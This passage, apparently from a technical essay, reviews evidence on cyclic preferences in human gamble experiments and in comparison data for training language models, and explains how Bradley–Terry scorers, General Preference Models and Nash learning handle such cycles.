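| Numbers, prizes 100 times as large | 327 | About 1% |
| Pie charts with numbers, students | 161 | 1.8% |
| Pie charts with numbers, web volunteers | 139 | 1.1% |
| Pie charts without numbers, both groups | 361 | 5.8% |

Most people preferred the gamble with the better chance of winning. In the first group, 220 of the 417 ranked the gambles E, C, A both times, while only five repeated the cycle Tversky predicted and five repeated its reverse. The estimate for this group fell from about 5% to 3% when Birnbaum and Gutierrez allowed some people to be more careless than others.

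Cycles were more common when people saw pie charts without numbers, perhaps because they couldn't tell similar slices apart. Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested this explanation against the semiorder with two extra choices. In one, people chose between a 5% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25, and a 5% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25. The other had the same prizes, but each gamble gave a 95% chance of its larger prize. Because the chances were the same for both gambles in each choice, someone following a semiorder would ignore them and choose the riskier gamble both times or the safer one both times. Most people instead chose the safer gamble at 5% and the riskier one at 95%. So did most of those who had seemed to follow Tversky's cycle, which suggests that they had misjudged the pie charts rather than followed a semiorder.

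These estimates could miss some cycles because they cover only A, C and E. Someone who ignores a difference of one step but notices a difference of two would prefer E to C, C to A and E to A, which is transitive, but would still have a cycle among A, B and C. Birnbaum and Gutierrez also applied a looser standard, similar to Tversky's, to all five gambles. People met it if they chose the larger prize in at least 75% of the choices between neighbours but preferred E to A. About 8% to 9% of people who saw only numbers did so, compared with 17% of the students and 27% of the web volunteers who saw pie charts without numbers. This standard doesn't correct for mistakes, so these figures probably overstate the number of true cycles.

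### Gambles that beat each other in turn

*Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Pogrebna and Butler, 2018) used a different design, with gambles that each had three equally likely prizes. The table shows one set of three gambles, with the prizes listed by the colour of a marble drawn from an urn, as in later experiments.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 | 15 | 3 | 11 |
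| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 27 | 5 | 5 | 12.33 |

X pays more than Y if the marble is red or white, Y pays more than Z if it is white or blue, and Z pays more than X if it is red or blue. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay the larger prize therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Pogrebna and Butler found cycles, but more of them ran in the opposite direction. A later analysis that corrected for mistakes estimated that the rate of true cycles averaged 18% across their 11 sets of gambles. In the four sets with the most cycles, the rate was 44%. Selecting the highest results inflates that figure, because some of them will have been high by luck.

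Two retests in 2023 used those four sets and the same kind of correction for mistakes. In the first, 22 people answered each question 60 times. One person's cycles followed the predicted pattern, and six others showed some cycles in at least one set. The estimated rate was 14%, and in several people the cycles emerged only after many sessions. The second retest was much shorter but had 220 students in its main analysis. Its estimated rate was 3%, still more than mistakes alone could easily explain. The larger sample makes 3% a better guide to how people respond to these gambles at first, but the second retest was too short to show what would happen after many sessions.

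### Evidence that cycles are more common

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four later versions of it in *Violations of transitive preference*, and found higher rates of cycles. In their main model, people weigh the better chance against the larger prize even when the differences are small, and the balance shifts steadily as the differences between the gambles grow.

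For the student described earlier, the model estimates the strength of preference for the larger prize as 2.52 − 0.98 × the number of steps between the gambles. A positive result favours the larger prize, and a negative one the better chance. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, converts the result into the probability that the student chooses the larger prize.

| Steps apart | Strength of preference | Predicted choice of the larger prize | Actual choice of the larger prize |
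|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | −0.42 | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | −1.40 | 20% | 15% |

The preference reverses between two and three steps, which produces the same cycles as a semiorder with a threshold of 10 percentage points. But the gradual change fits this student's choices better than a sudden switch.

The five experiments began with 116 people. Depending on the statistical method, models that break weak stochastic transitivity fit best for 29% or 35% of them. A mixture of transitive rankings can also break that rule, so models that break the triangle inequality are more relevant, and these fit best for 16% or 23%. All these percentages include 26 people whom pre-tests screened out, so their later choices are unknown. Without them, the triangle inequality figures rise to 20% and 30%. The results varied widely between experiments. By the method that found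 more cycles, models that break the triangle inequality fit best for only 1 of the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, compared with 11 of 30 people who made their choices in a brain scanner.

Ranyard and colleagues then used some of each person's choices to predict the rest. A model that breaks weak stochastic transitivity fit best for 19 of the 29 people they expected to break it, but for only 4 of the 31 others. This is good evidence that the patterns are stable, but a person who switched among several rankings in fixed proportions would also show stable patterns. None of the models they compared combined changing rankings with occasional mistakes, which together could break the triangle inequality without a true cycle.

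Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to separate preferences from mistakes using the time people take to choose. People tend to choose more slowly and make more mistakes when they find two options almost equally good, so mistakes tend to be slow. They infer that someone truly prefers X to Y if, for every possible time limit, the person chose X within that limit at least as often as Y. If every preference in a cycle passes this test, random mistakes cannot explain the cycle, whatever their pattern, as long as stronger preferences produce faster choices and the random variation averages out to zero.

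One person in the brain-scanner experiment chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the same person chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. All three preferences passed the test. This person preferred the better chance when the gambles were close together and the larger prize when they were further apart, so the cycle runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that series of small trade-offs like this were the most common source of cycles.

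They analysed the brain-scanner experiment and another with 60 people. Counting only loops where every preference passed the test, the median person's preferences were cyclic in 9.1% of loops in the brain-scanner experiment and 19.7% in the other. These are shares of each person's loops, not of people. Because both medians are above zero, at least half the people in each experiment had at least one cycle, far more than Birnbaum and Gutierrez's estimates suggest.

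However, the method's guarantee applies to a person's true choice rates and response times, and the brain-scanner experiment had only about 20 answers per pair from which to estimate them. With 20 answers, a 60% share means 12 against 8, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in about a quarter of sets of 20 flips. The response times add information, but some of the cycles could still be due to chance. The method could also classify only 21% of the possible loops in the larger experiment and 54% in the other, and those loops may not be typical.

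### How common are true cycles?

An estimated 1% to 30% of people have a true cycle when they choose among gambles designed to produce one. The lower end comes from asking the same question twice and showing the chances as numbers, and the upper end comes from Ranyard and colleagues' reanalysis. The response-time results could put the share higher. The lower part of the range seems more likely for people who have not been through a pre-test, because the largest samples, corrected for mistakes, gave estimates of 1% to 6%. Cycles are probably even rarer in ordinary choices, since few everyday options are designed to produce them.

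Cycles are more common when differences are hard to see, such as when gambles are shown as pie charts without numbers. They may also become more common when people make the same kind of choice over many sessions, perhaps because they settle into a rule such as picking the gamble that wins more often.

None of these experiments involved choices about pains, lives or populations, so their rates may not apply to spectrum arguments. We can't tell from Temkin's polls or Cowell and colleagues' study how often people would form a cycle if they judged every step of a spectrum several times.

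A mistake or a change of mind usually explains a cycle in one labeller's comparisons better than a cyclic preference does. Researchers can ask the same questions again to help distinguish these explanations, and can use the same check on a language model. A cycle that returns each time is much stronger evidence of a cyclic preference than one that appears once.

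## How many cycles are in the comparison data that models learn from?

Researchers have measured rates of cycles in only a few datasets, where people or models compared every pair in a set of options. In the best-documented of these, cycles were less common than they would be by chance, but not rare. Most training datasets contain too few comparisons per prompt to show whether the underlying preferences are cyclic.

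### Cycles among consistent annotators

The Condorcet cycle described earlier needed only three annotators with transitive rankings. Ann ranked the answers A > B > C, Ben ranked them B > C > A, and Cleo ranked them C > A > B.

If three annotators each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Twelve of these produce a cycle: three people can hold Ann, Ben and Cleo's rankings in six ways, and the reversed rankings in six more. The probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%, and it rises to about 8.8% with a very large number of annotators. Both figures are well below the 25% expected if the annotators guessed each comparison separately, because here each annotator's choices are consistent.

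In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) instead treat every possible split of a population among the six rankings as equally likely. About 6% of splits produce a cycle. A cycle doesn't require an even three-way split. If 30% of people hold each of Ann's, Ben's and Cleo's rankings and the other 10% rank the answers C, B, A, majorities of 60%, 60% and 70% still form a cycle.

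Neither assumption is realistic, because people's opinions about answers are not random. Where people broadly agree, larger groups usually produce fewer cycles, since individual differences cancel out. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of non-political polls with at least ten votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100. Comparison datasets often have only a few annotators per pair, so individual differences cancel out less.

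### Why more answers make a cycle more likely

The probability of at least one cycle grows with the number of answers. Suppose three annotators each rank 30 answers at random, and we split the answers into ten groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle, independently of the others. The chance that no group contains one is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56%, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least 44%. With 300 answers, the same calculation gives at least 99.7%. The true probabilities are higher because a cycle can also involve answers from different groups.

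Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for annotators who tend to agree. In their model, each answer has a weight, and an answer with weight 3 is three times as likely to be an annotator's first choice as one with weight 1. The annotator makes each later choice from the remaining answers in the same way. If there are at least three annotators and all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the probability of a cycle among n answers is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂. This bound approaches 100% as n grows.

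The limits on the weights matter because if hundreds of answers all have weights between, say, 1 and 3, many of them must be almost equally good, and people's rankings of those answers will be close to random. The theorem also shows only that a cycle exists somewhere. The cycle might involve three mediocre answers, while everyone agrees on the best one.

However, Liu and colleagues also show that, in the same model, an answer that beats all the others by majority vote becomes unlikely as the number of answers, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability that such a winner exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as many answers make a winner about ten times less likely. A language model can give an enormous number of different answers to most prompts, but annotators see only a few of them.

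### Designs, films and sushi

Some of the most complete recent data come from graphic design. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare images that four AI models had generated from the same prompt. Two groups of five designers judged the images on nine criteria between them, including typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. For each prompt, every designer compared all six pairs of images, with no ties allowed.

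Zhu and colleagues found no cycles in any individual designer's choices, across 3,600 sets of four images. This is surprising, since someone who errs on 5% of comparisons would produce a cycle in nearly 5% of triples. The designers kept choosing "until their ranking was settled", so the procedure may have prevented cycles. The result is weak evidence that individual designers never have cyclic preferences.

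The majority preferences of the five designers formed a cycle on 6.2% to 15.0% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Over all nine criteria, they formed cycles on 84 of 720 prompts, or 11.7%. If the designers had ranked the images at random, the rate would have been 21.1%, or about 152 prompts.

This baseline is the chance of at least one cycle among four images, so it is not comparable with the 25% chance for a single triple. It also assumes that each designer has a transitive ranking. If the designers had flipped a coin for every comparison, the majority verdicts would be coin flips too. Only 24 of the 64 possible sets of six verdicts match a ranking, so 62.5% of prompts would contain a cycle.

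Zhu and colleagues applied the same test to three older datasets, repeatedly drawing four options and five people from each.

| What people ranked | Share of sets with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Graphic designs (all nine criteria) | 11.7% |
| Types of sushi | 10.7% |
| AI-generated images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |
| Random rankings, for comparison | 21.1% |

The image figure covers only the four best image generators in HPSv2. Including much weaker ones would probably have lowered the rate further, because people would agree about which images were worst. The MovieLens figure comes from ratings of one to five stars, which often tie, so it may depend on how ties were broken.

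The designers split three to two in about 47% of comparisons, so each of those results would have reversed if one designer in the majority had changed their mind. Some of the cycles might therefore disappear if more designers judged the same images.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking and do not belong to factions with conflicting tastes, since factions would push the rate of cycles above chance. Three factions like Ann, Ben and Cleo would have that effect, but not all factions would. If three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and the other two rank them D, C, B, A, the larger faction wins every vote and no cycle appears, so a low rate of cycles doesn't rule out deep disagreement.

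### Language models judging long answers

A single LLM judge can produce cycles without any disagreement between annotators. LFQA-HP-1M is a dataset of 1.3 million human choices between long answers to questions. The paper introducing it also tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on a sample of these questions. Each model picked the better of two answers three times, with no option to declare a tie, and its majority choice counted.

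| Judge | Rate of cycles | Agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | 68.3% |

Guessing would produce a cycle in 25% of all triples. However, the test treats a triple as untestable if B beats both A and C, because the comparison between A and C then can't complete a cycle. If the rates exclude these triples, six of the eight possible outcomes remain and two of them are cycles, so the rate from guessing rises to at least 33%. All three models produced cycles much less often than that.

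These cycles don't necessarily reflect cyclic preferences. Under the earlier formula for independent mistakes, errors on 5% of comparisons would be enough to explain GPT-4o's rate of cycles, and errors on 19% would be enough to explain Gemini's. Taking the majority of three attempts removes some random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Gemini produced more than three times as many cycles as GPT-4o but agreed with people almost as often. The rate of cycles is therefore weak evidence of which of these models better judges what people prefer.

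### Inconsistent ratings are not cycles

People can also be inconsistent when they score items rather than compare them. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated AI answers, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. Among pairs of similar items rated by the same person, 136 of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) had ratings at least 15 points apart.

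In 44 of the PRISM pairs, an identical answer to an identical prompt was rated twice, and the two ratings differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people giving a rating when they had no real preference.

The PluriHarms figure is harder to interpret because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some of the differences in ratings were justified. In the other three pairs, where both prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

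None of these results measures how often cycles occur, because the study compares two ratings of the same or similar items, and a cycle requires at least three comparisons that cannot all fit one ranking.

Unstable ratings could still cause cycles when people compare answers in pairs. For example, one person in PRISM rated the same neutral AI reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Suppose this person consistently values two other replies, B and C, at 70 and 60. If they value the first reply, A, at 87 when comparing it with B but at 54 when comparing it with C, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The PRISM data do not show how often this happens.

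Adding more annotators would not necessarily remove the effect either. In PluriHarms, people with less consistent ratings also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Because their ratings were lower as well as noisier, pooling more ratings would not average out the difference.

### Why most training data cannot show a cycle

A preference cycle can appear only where the comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. Most training data contain almost no such loops. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts these loops in the training comparisons of two datasets, excluding ties.

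| Dataset | Prompts | Prompts with only one compared pair | Prompts with a closed loop of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 6,765 | 6,764 | 0 |
| HelpSteer3 | 22,756 | 22,112 | 1 |

The one closed loop in HelpSteer3 may not be a preference cycle, because its verdicts may be transitive. If the annotators had flipped a coin for every comparison, a loop of three comparisons would be a preference cycle 25% of the time, and a longer loop less often. Random labels would therefore produce, on average, at most 0.25 cycles across both datasets, so we would learn almost nothing about the annotators' preferences from finding no cycles.

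Collecting data this way lets a developer cover more prompts on the same budget. Comparing every pair among four answers to one prompt takes six comparisons, enough to cover six different prompts with one comparison each. A developer who wants a model to handle many kinds of requests may prefer the wider coverage.

Researchers can construct cycles to study how models train on them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* does this with UltraFeedback, a dataset that has four answers per prompt and rates each answer on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It selects three answers so that A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third, then records each result as a preference. These data are useful for testing what models can learn, but not for estimating how common cycles are.

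Adding more annotators to each pair would not solve the problem. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal the mixture of preferences in a group. For example, suppose half of one group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, each of the six possible rankings is equally common. Both groups split 50–50 on every pair, although only the first contains two opposed factions. Asking each person to rank all three answers would reveal the difference.

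People also rarely judge the same item twice, so researchers usually cannot use repeated answers to tell stable cycles from mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets lack the repeated items needed to measure inconsistency.

### Many close comparisons, few distant ones

Developers usually get the answers for a comparison by sampling the same model several times, so the answers tend to be similar. Using several models may not help much. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that answers from different models are still too alike to reveal people's preferences on even two of the main ways values vary around the world. It proposes choosing answers so that picking one makes similar ones less likely to be picked.

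Similar answers make some cycles more likely and others harder to detect. *ELSPR* (2025), which describes a way to filter cyclic verdicts out of training data for LLM judges, suggests that judges produce cycles when they can't see the small differences between answers. It compares this to trying to tell apart neighbouring shades between yellow and orange. If annotators compared every pair among several similar answers, many of the resulting cycles would probably be mistakes of this kind.

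Cycles can also arise when answers differ in several ways. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities, and rates the answers as follows.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and style, and C beats A on clarity and style. Preferring whichever answer wins on two of the three qualities therefore creates a cycle. This kind of cycle will not appear if the answers are too similar to differ on these qualities.

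The cycles in spectrum arguments are even harder to detect in such data, which rarely include the distant comparisons that would reveal them. A scorer fitted to these data must therefore extrapolate from close comparisons to distant ones. With only one pair per prompt, even the small steps come from different prompts. To test for a spectrum cycle, researchers would need a series of answers to the same prompt, comparisons between neighbours, and at least one comparison between the first answer and the last.

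## What does a model learn when its comparisons conflict?

A scorer trained on a cycle must contradict at least one of the judgments in it. Which ones it contradicts depends largely on how often each pair appears in the data. A model that judges pairs directly can reproduce the whole cycle, but then no answer is best, and developers need some other target for training the agent.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

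The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer to a prompt a score r. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Developers usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable.

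Writing the formula in odds makes it easier to check against a cycle. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and in this model the odds of A over B are e^(r(A) − r(B)). The score differences cancel around a loop, so the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, the odds are 2 to 1 for each pair and multiply to 8, so no scores can produce these probabilities.

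The same rule also restricts data without cycles. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the rule requires A to beat C with odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. Real preferences may well be transitive without following this rule.

Scores that match only the direction of each majority exist whenever the majorities contain no cycle, but maximum likelihood does not always find them.

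### Which judgments the scorer overrules

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the training data. The proof assumes that there is plenty of data and that both answers in each comparison come from the same source. An answer with a higher average win rate therefore gets a higher score, even if it loses to a lower-scoring answer when people compare the two directly.

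Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. These majorities are transitive, and A beats both of the others. But if all three answers are equally common in the data, the scorer ranks B first, because B wins an average of 74% of its comparisons and A wins only 51%.

When preferences form a cycle, the ranking can depend entirely on how often each answer is sampled. The table below uses a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. In the last three rows, one answer makes up half of the sampled answers and the other two make up a quarter each.

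| Most common answer | Ranking by fitted score | Judgment overruled |
|---|---|---|
| None | All equal | None, but every prediction is 50% |
| A | C, A, B | B over C |
| B | A, B, C | C over A |
| C | B, C, A | A over B |

People's preferences are the same in every row. The answer that beats the common one has the highest average win rate. For the two rarer answers, the pair it has the least data on, the scorer predicts the opposite of people's actual preference. When C is the common answer, the scorer predicts that people will choose A over B only 42% of the time, B over C 54% of the time, and C over A 54% of the time.

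Munos and colleagues prove that whenever no Bradley–Terry scores match the preferences exactly, changing how often each answer appears can change the scores. An agent's answers change during training, so if developers collect new comparisons of the updated agent's answers, a scorer fitted to them may rank the same answers differently even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### Ten options in a row

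Suppose ten options form a short spectrum. People prefer each option to the one before it 90% of the time, but they prefer the last to the first only 5% of the time. The data contain only w comparisons of each neighbouring pair and v comparisons of the first and last options.

The nine steps are alike, so the best fit spaces the scores evenly. If each option scores x more than the one before, the last scores 9x more than the first. A larger x improves the fit to the neighbouring pairs until σ(x) reaches 0.9, but it worsens the fit to the end pair whenever σ(9x) is above 0.05. The best x balances the two effects:

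w(0.9 − σ(x)) = v(σ(9x) − 0.05)

| Comparisons of each neighbouring pair | Step x | Predicted: an option over the one before | Predicted: last over first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pairs only (v = 0) | 2.20 | 90% | Over 99.99% |
| 100 for each end comparison | 2.10 | 89% | Over 99.99% |
| 10 for each end comparison | 1.42 | 80.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 2 for each end comparison | 0.14 | 53.5% | 78% |
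| 1 for each end comparison | −0.02 | 49.5% | 46% |

When the scorer is trained only on neighbouring pairs, the last option scores 19.8 more than the first. Each option is preferred to the one before it by 9 to 1, so over nine steps the scores imply odds of 9⁹, or about 387 million to 1, in favour of the last option over the first, although people actually prefer the first by 19 to 1.

A few end comparisons barely change the scorer's prediction for the ends. With ten comparisons of each neighbouring pair for every end comparison, the ends account for one comparison in 91, and the scorer is still almost certain that people prefer the last option to the first. The order reverses only when w falls below 1.125v. At that point, the scorer predicts close to 50% for each of the nine neighbouring pairs, even though people agree on them 90% of the time, because one number per option cannot express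 both strong preferences between neighbours and the opposite preference between the ends.

The top rows are more realistic because training data rarely include comparisons between distant options. The example is still simplified, because a real scorer computes its scores from the text of the answers and so cannot adjust ten scores freely. What it has learned from other prompts might also make the chain's scores rise less steeply.

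These scores shape the agent in the next stage of training. Raheja and Pochhi give the formula for the ideal result. The agent's probability of giving answer y is proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of giving y, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. If β is 1, the scores fitted to neighbouring pairs multiply the odds of the last option against the first by 387 million. With equal numbers of end comparisons, training multiplies those odds by about 0.83. A stronger penalty, with β at 10, would reduce the factor of 387 million to about 7.

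The scorer has no cycle in any of these cases. But when the data consist mostly of small steps, it ranks the end of the chain highest, and training moves the agent there.

### Models that can represent a cycle

A pairwise preference model avoids this problem because its prediction for the two ends does not have to follow from its predictions for the neighbours. Munos and colleagues suggest building one from a language model that is prompted with "which is better, 1 or 2?" and trained further on human judgments. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, the model learns the share of people who prefer each answer in a pair, however often that pair appears. When data is limited, its estimates will be worse for kinds of pairs that are rare in its training data, so it could still misjudge the two ends of a spectrum if nobody had compared anything like them.

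*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model processes the two answers in order, so swapping them can change which one it prefers. Shuffling the order during training reduces the effect but does not remove it. A developer could run the model on both orders and average the results, but this doubles the computation.

Their own General Preference Model processes each answer separately, as a scorer does, but gives it several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, a and b, and the strength of the preference for answer i over answer j is

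s(i over j) = b(i) × a(j) − a(i) × b(j).

The logistic function turns this strength into a probability, P(i over j) = σ(s(i over j)). Swapping the answers only changes the sign of s, so their order cannot affect which one the model prefers.

The two numbers are coordinates, so each answer is a point on a plane. If the points lie on a circle of radius 1, s is the sine of the angle from j to i, and each answer beats every answer less than half a turn behind it. Rock-paper-scissors then fits at three equally spaced angles:

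- Paper is at 0°.
- Scissors is at 120°, and beats paper.
- Rock is at 240°, and beats scissors.
- Paper, a further 120° round, beats rock.

Each strength is sin 120°, or 0.87, which gives the winner a 70% chance. Scaling up all the strengths brings the chances closer to 100%. If a is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to b(i) − b(j), which is the Bradley–Terry model again. Giving each answer more pairs of numbers and adding up their contributions lets the model represent more complicated patterns and, with enough pairs, any set of pairwise preferences.

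The General Preference Model also requires less computation than a pairwise model. To rank ten answers, it needs ten runs followed by simple arithmetic, while a pairwise model needs 45 runs, or 90 if the developer checks both orders.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four sets of artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback's ratings, like those described earlier. It predicted every preference correctly in all four sets. A Bradley–Terry scorer, which could get at most 67% right, got between 50% and 63%.

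### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Two numbers per answer are enough to represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle, but not if a fourth answer beats all three. The numbers place each answer on a circle, where it beats any answer that it is less than half a turn ahead of. Three answers that form a cycle never fit within half a turn, so no fourth answer can be less than half a turn ahead of them all. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that adding more numbers helps with some cycles, but that however many are used, there is a cycle for which the model cannot represent an overall winner.

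Its solution is to give each answer an ordinary score as well:

s(i over j) = r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j),

where c is the General Preference Model's formula. The cyclic part c has a limited size, so a sufficiently high score r makes an answer beat every member of a cycle.

Any set of pairwise strengths splits into a ranking and a cyclic part in this way. Suppose the strengths are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 1 for C over A. Each answer's score is its average strength against all three answers, counting 0 against itself, so A scores 1/3, B scores 0, and C scores −1/3.

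| Comparison | Strength | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The ranking is A, B, C, and the remainder is a perfectly even cycle, which in this example is much stronger than the ranking.

A trained model does not necessarily separate the ranking cleanly from the cyclic part. In theory, the points that represent the cyclic part average to the centre of the circle. In one trained version, their average was (0.13, −0.51), about halfway to the edge, so the "cyclic" part probably also contained some of the ranking.

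The combined model did slightly better than its rivals on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a scorer can pick the best of four answers. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, it scored 57.6%, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry and 56.4% for the better General Preference Model. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, it scored 71.0%, against 70.1% for both rivals.

These gains are weak evidence that cycles matter in ordinary data. The benchmark isn't designed to contain cycles, and extra numbers could help a scorer for other reasons. On questions with several equally good answers, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* presents as a particular strength of the method, the method beat the best rival by 0.98 points with both base models. Scores on those questions move in steps of 0.98 points, so the lead appears to be a single question. Small design choices also changed scores by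 about as much as some of the gains. For example, removing one of the model's constraints raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter version from 70.7% to 71.3%.

### Training against an opponent

When preferences form a cycle, it isn't obvious what to train the agent toward. Developers who have a scorer can reward answers for high scores. If they have pairwise probabilities instead, they can reward the agent for winning comparisons, but they have to choose what to compare its answers against.

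If the opponent never changes, the cycle effectively disappears, because each answer has a fixed win rate against that opponent (the starting model, for example), which works as a score. Which answer in the cycle scores highest then depends on the answers the starting model tends to give, just as a scorer's ranking depends on which answers are common in its data.

Training an agent against its own latest version can go in circles. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the agent always answers A. C has the highest win rate against A, so training moves the agent to C. The next update moves it to B, and the third moves it back to A, even though people prefer each new version to the one before it.

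Smaller updates can cycle too. In one common method, each update multiplies an answer's probability by e^(η × win rate), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose each majority is two-thirds and the agent answers A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. C wins 53% of its comparisons against this mixture, A wins 52% and B wins 45%, so C becomes more common. As C spreads, B starts to win more often, and as B spreads, so does A.

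In this example the swings also grow. If η is 1 and the three answers start out almost equally common, a small imbalance takes about 65 updates to go round the cycle, and by then it is about a third larger. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can counteract this growth.

Munos and colleagues note that many standard methods may oscillate in this way, although the average of all the versions converges. The convergence proof in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also covers only the average. But developers normally deploy the final version, and storing every earlier version of a large language model to average them would take a lot of memory.

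A standard benchmark might not reveal cycling. For example, AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an agent's answers beat those of one fixed model. If A, B and C all do equally well against that model, the agent's win rate stays the same while the agent cycles through them.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback aims for a policy that no other policy beats on average. A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent gives each possible answer. Munos and colleagues define the target as

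π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′).

Each policy π has a worst opponent, the policy π′ that does best against it. The Nash equilibrium is the policy with the highest win rate against its own worst opponent. That win rate can't exceed 50%, because every policy ties with itself, and game theory guarantees that some policy reaches 50%.

In the three-answer cycle, let a, b and c be the probabilities that the Nash policy answers A, B and C. The policy must win at least half its comparisons against any opponent. Against an opponent that always answers A, this requires c ≥ b, because C beats A and A beats B. Similarly, it requires a ≥ c against one that always answers B, and b ≥ a against one that always answers C. So a ≥ c ≥ b ≥ a, which is possible only if all three are equal. The Nash policy therefore gives each answer one-third of the time.

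If the majorities change slightly, the Nash policy changes slightly. Munos and colleagues describe a population that produces this cycle. If one of its groups shrinks by one percentage point and the other two grow by equal amounts, the majority for A over B weakens. The Nash policy then gives A and B 33.8% of the time each and C 32.3% of the time. A fully optimised agent trained on Bradley–Terry scores would always answer B. If the same group grew by one percentage point instead, that agent would always answer A.

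Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash policy mixes answers exactly when no answer beats all the others by majority vote. If one answer does, the agent always gives it, even if the rest form cycles. If there is no such winner and there are no ties, the agent mixes at least three answers. These results leave out the penalty for departing from the starting model, which can preserve some variety in any policy.

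To prevent circling, Munos and colleagues train the agent against a blend of its current version and the starting model. They prove that the latest policy, not just the average policy, approaches the equilibrium of a game that includes the penalty. Their bound on the distance to that equilibrium shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates. The proof applies when the method can adjust each answer's probability separately, which training a language model only approximates.

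Munos and colleagues also tried the method on a summarisation task, comparing 14 versions of a model with PaLM 2, an older language model, as the judge. One Nash-trained version beat all 13 others, including the version trained with ordinary RLHF, which it beat 60% of the time. Three of the other versions formed a cycle. The RLHF version beat a self-play version 51.1% of the time, the self-play version beat another Nash-trained version 50.1% of the time, and that version beat the RLHF version 50.1% of the time. Margins this small could easily be due to chance. They did not tune each method, and they present the experiment as an illustration, not as proof that Nash learning is better.

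### Do agents benefit from cyclic preferences?

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with their General Preference Model (GPM) and compared it with one trained on Bradley–Terry scores. After three rounds with the smaller scorers, the GPM agent's answers beat GPT-4-turbo's 48.3% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the Bradley–Terry agent. But the GPM agent's answers were also 20% longer. After a correction for length, its win rate was 37.7%, below the Bradley–Terry agent's 42.2%, so the judge may have been rewarding length.

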